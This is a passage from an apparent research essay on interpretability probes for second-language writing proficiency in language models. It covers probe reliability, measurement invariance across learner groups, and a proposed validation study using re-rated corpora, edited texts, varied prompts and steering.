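Noël also tried 12 versions of the method that all fitted a published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. In another check, Noël shuffled the labels so that the direction carried no information about testing. The scores still reached 70% to 116% of those published in one of the earlier studies. One reason may be that the test examples were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, and a classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from their words alone.

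### What carries over to proficiency

Comparing models on proficiency carries the same risk. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan compared seven models using one instruction, and a different model might have done best with another instruction. For school essays, Chi and colleagues found that removing the instruction lowered the probes' scores considerably.

The effect may differ in size for a proficiency probe, which learns from labelled texts and uses the prompt only as a frame. In Noël's experiment, the prompts were the only difference between the two conditions. The choice of texts also matters more when the texts vary. With Noël's prompts, the direction from a single task text had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. In another researcher's set, where the examples varied in wording, the cosine was only 0.14. A proficiency probe therefore probably needs many texts as well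 as several prompts.

The 0.8% also concerns differences between models. An analysis of how well a probe distinguishes learners has to treat the learner as the object of measurement. Gui (2026) does this in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* for 300 candidates in a Cambridge English examination, who each wrote two texts. Gui trained four kinds of small scoring model on the vectors from each of six unchanged language models, which makes 24 probes.

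Differences between candidates accounted for 31.1% of the variance. The choice of language model and scoring model hardly affected the average score, but the probes often disagreed about particular candidates and texts. Gui's estimates imply the following indices of dependability:

| | One probe | All 24 probes |
|---|---|---|
| One text per candidate | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Two texts per candidate | 0.43 | 0.76 |

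The figures for one probe are conservative because the design counts some real disagreement between probes as random error. They still suggest that one probe's score for one text is a poor measure of a learner's proficiency.

But a dependable score may not measure proficiency. If some candidates always write more than others and all 24 probes score longer texts higher, the scores will be highly repeatable. Generalizability theory can show that a probe measures something stable about the learner, but other evidence is needed to identify what it measures.

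### The same score for the same level

Part of that evidence is measurement invariance, which requires that a score mean the same thing in every group. For a probe, learners at the same level should have the same distribution of scores whatever their first language, the language they are learning or the writing task:

P(score | level, group) = P(score | level)

In a simple model, the probe's score is a + b × level, plus random error. Invariance then requires a, b and the spread of the errors to be the same in every group. In this invented example, the probe is correct for the first group only:

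| True level | Group 1 (a = 0, b = 1) | Group 2 (a = −0.5, b = 1) | Group 3 (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 (2) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B1 (3) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| B2 (4) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C1 (5) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Everyone in group 2 scores half a level too low, which a constant correction would fix. In group 3, the probe scores B1 learners correctly but gives a C1 learner the score for B2. The probe ranks the learners within each group perfectly, so rank correlations within a corpus would reveal neither problem.

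A test for bias in a probe has to compare learners at the same level, because a difference in average scores between groups may reflect a real difference in proficiency. Unreliable ratings can distort even this comparison. Suppose two groups average 3 and 4, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 within each group. Among learners rated 3.5, the expected true level is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 in the first group and 3.6 in the second. A fair probe would then seem to favour the second group by 0.2 levels. More ratings per learner would shrink this false difference.

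Tests that people design and mark don't always meet the invariance requirement either. According to *Examining Parameter Invariance in a General Diagnostic Classification Model*, studies of second-language ability have variously found full, partial or no invariance across native languages and other groupings. A useful standard would therefore be that a probe is at least as invariant as the human marks. Invariance between target languages is the hardest kind to test, because raters must apply the same standard to, say, German and Czech.

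### One feasible study

A study that combined these checks could start with 100 texts from each of six corpora: the German and Czech parts of MERLIN, the English corpora CEFR-ASAG and ICLE500, and the Portuguese corpora COPLE2 and PEAPL2. The two MERLIN corpora differ mainly in language, while the corpora in each of the other pairs differ mainly in tasks and learners, so holding out one corpus at a time would help separate the effects of language from those of tasks and learners.

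One panel would re-rate all 600 texts without seeing the original labels. The raters for the four languages would train together on the same criteria. Each text would be scored for grammar, vocabulary, organisation, fit to the reader and holistic quality, with a different pair of raters for each score to limit the halo effect. At three minutes per mark, the 6,000 marks would take 300 hours.

Examinations usually set different writing tasks at different levels, so existing corpora can't fully separate the two. The researchers would therefore recruit 120 learners of English, 30 at each level from A2 to C1, half of them Spanish speakers and half Japanese speakers. All would write on the same four tasks, with the same length limits. A separate test of reading and speaking would determine their levels. The same panel could mark these 480 texts in another 240 hours.

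With four texts per learner, the researchers could estimate how much of the variance in the probe's scores comes from learners and how much from tasks. They could also test for invariance, meaning whether learners at the same level get the same scores on average whichever of the two first languages they speak. If learners' average scores have a standard deviation of half a level around the values expected for their levels, the difference in means between two groups of 60 would have a standard error of about 0.09 levels, so a half-level bias would be easy to detect.

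The next step is to edit 60 of the texts so that one trait changes at a time. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, show useful ways to do this. They had GPT-4 Turbo correct errors, and they also misspelled words at random and shuffled sentences to damage organisation. Shuffling is especially useful because it leaves length and vocabulary unchanged. They used seven measures, including text length, sentence length, word rarity and error density, to check the versions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and found that correcting errors hardly affected the complexity of the vocabulary or sentences.

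But such measures can miss side effects. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the simplified version has lost the original's paragraph breaks, which could affect its mark for organisation. The panel should therefore receive the edited texts mixed in with the originals and mark every trait.

The researchers would run every text through several models with ten different prompts. Some prompts would ask for a grade, and others would only ask the model to read the text or reply to it. The researchers would choose layers and other settings using only the training corpora, and publish the results for every prompt. They would then repeat the whole procedure with levels shuffled within each corpus and task, to see how high a meaningless direction can score.

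For the steering test, the researchers would add the directions while models continued unfinished learner texts. They would compare the effects with those of random directions and a direction for text length, setting the strengths so that all of them disturb unrelated text equally. Raters would mark the outputs without knowing which ones came from steering.

Each part of the study addresses a different rival explanation:

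| Part of the study | Rival explanation | Result that would count against representation |
|---|---|---|
| One panel for all corpora | Probes fail on new corpora only because the labelling standards differ | They still fail when all the labels follow one standard |
| Different raters for each trait | The trait probes have learned a halo effect | Each probe predicts the marks for other traits as well as those for its own |
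| Same tasks at every level | The probe recognises the writing task | It can't rank learners who wrote on the same task |
| Edited versions | The probe reads length, topic or a different trait | Its score doesn't follow the panel's marks when one trait changes |
| Ten prompts | The result depends on one wording | The ranking of texts changes with the prompt, or shuffled levels do as well |
| Held-out corpora | The probe relies on features of particular corpora | It ranks texts in a new corpus no better than a surface baseline |
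| Steering | The information is there but the model doesn't use it | The writing changes no more than it does with a random or length direction |

Failing one test would not settle whether the model represents proficiency. A probe might fail on held-out corpora because of how the researchers trained it, for instance, but the failure would be more serious if probes trained on the crossed tasks and edited texts also failed. If a probe passed every test except steering, proficiency would be robustly decodable, but there would be no evidence that the model uses it when writing.

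The researchers should also decide before the study what counts as failure. Noël describes setting a threshold for how often two halves of the data had to agree on the sign of a trend. When the results fell short, Noël chose a different measure and threshold that the results passed, but later dropped the new criterion.

### If no single variable exists

If proficiency is a composite, a model may have no single internal variable for it. A probe for overall proficiency may then succeed by adding up separate representations of grammar, vocabulary, organisation and fit to the reader.

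The edited texts would help to detect this. Suppose that an editor corrects the grammar of a text, that the panel's grammar mark rises by one level, and that its marks for the other three traits stay the same. Suppose also that the holistic score is the average of the four. If the model has only a common variable, to which each trait contributes a quarter, every probe must read that variable:

| What the model represents | Grammar probe | Vocabulary probe | Holistic probe |
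|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate traits | +1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| One common variable | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The holistic probe gives the same result in both cases, so a study that recorded only a holistic score could not distinguish them. The vocabulary probe can, provided that it has not learned to infer vocabulary from grammar. Because the two are correlated in most learner texts, its training data should include other texts edited to change one without the other.

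Steering the model along the grammar direction would test the same distinction in its own writing. If the traits are separate, steering should reduce errors without changing the range of vocabulary. If a common variable controls both, steering should also widen the vocabulary.

A model could also have a general variable alongside separate traits, as in the structure that best fitted the Aptis test answers. Improving the grammar would then raise the vocabulary probe's score, but by less than the grammar probe's.
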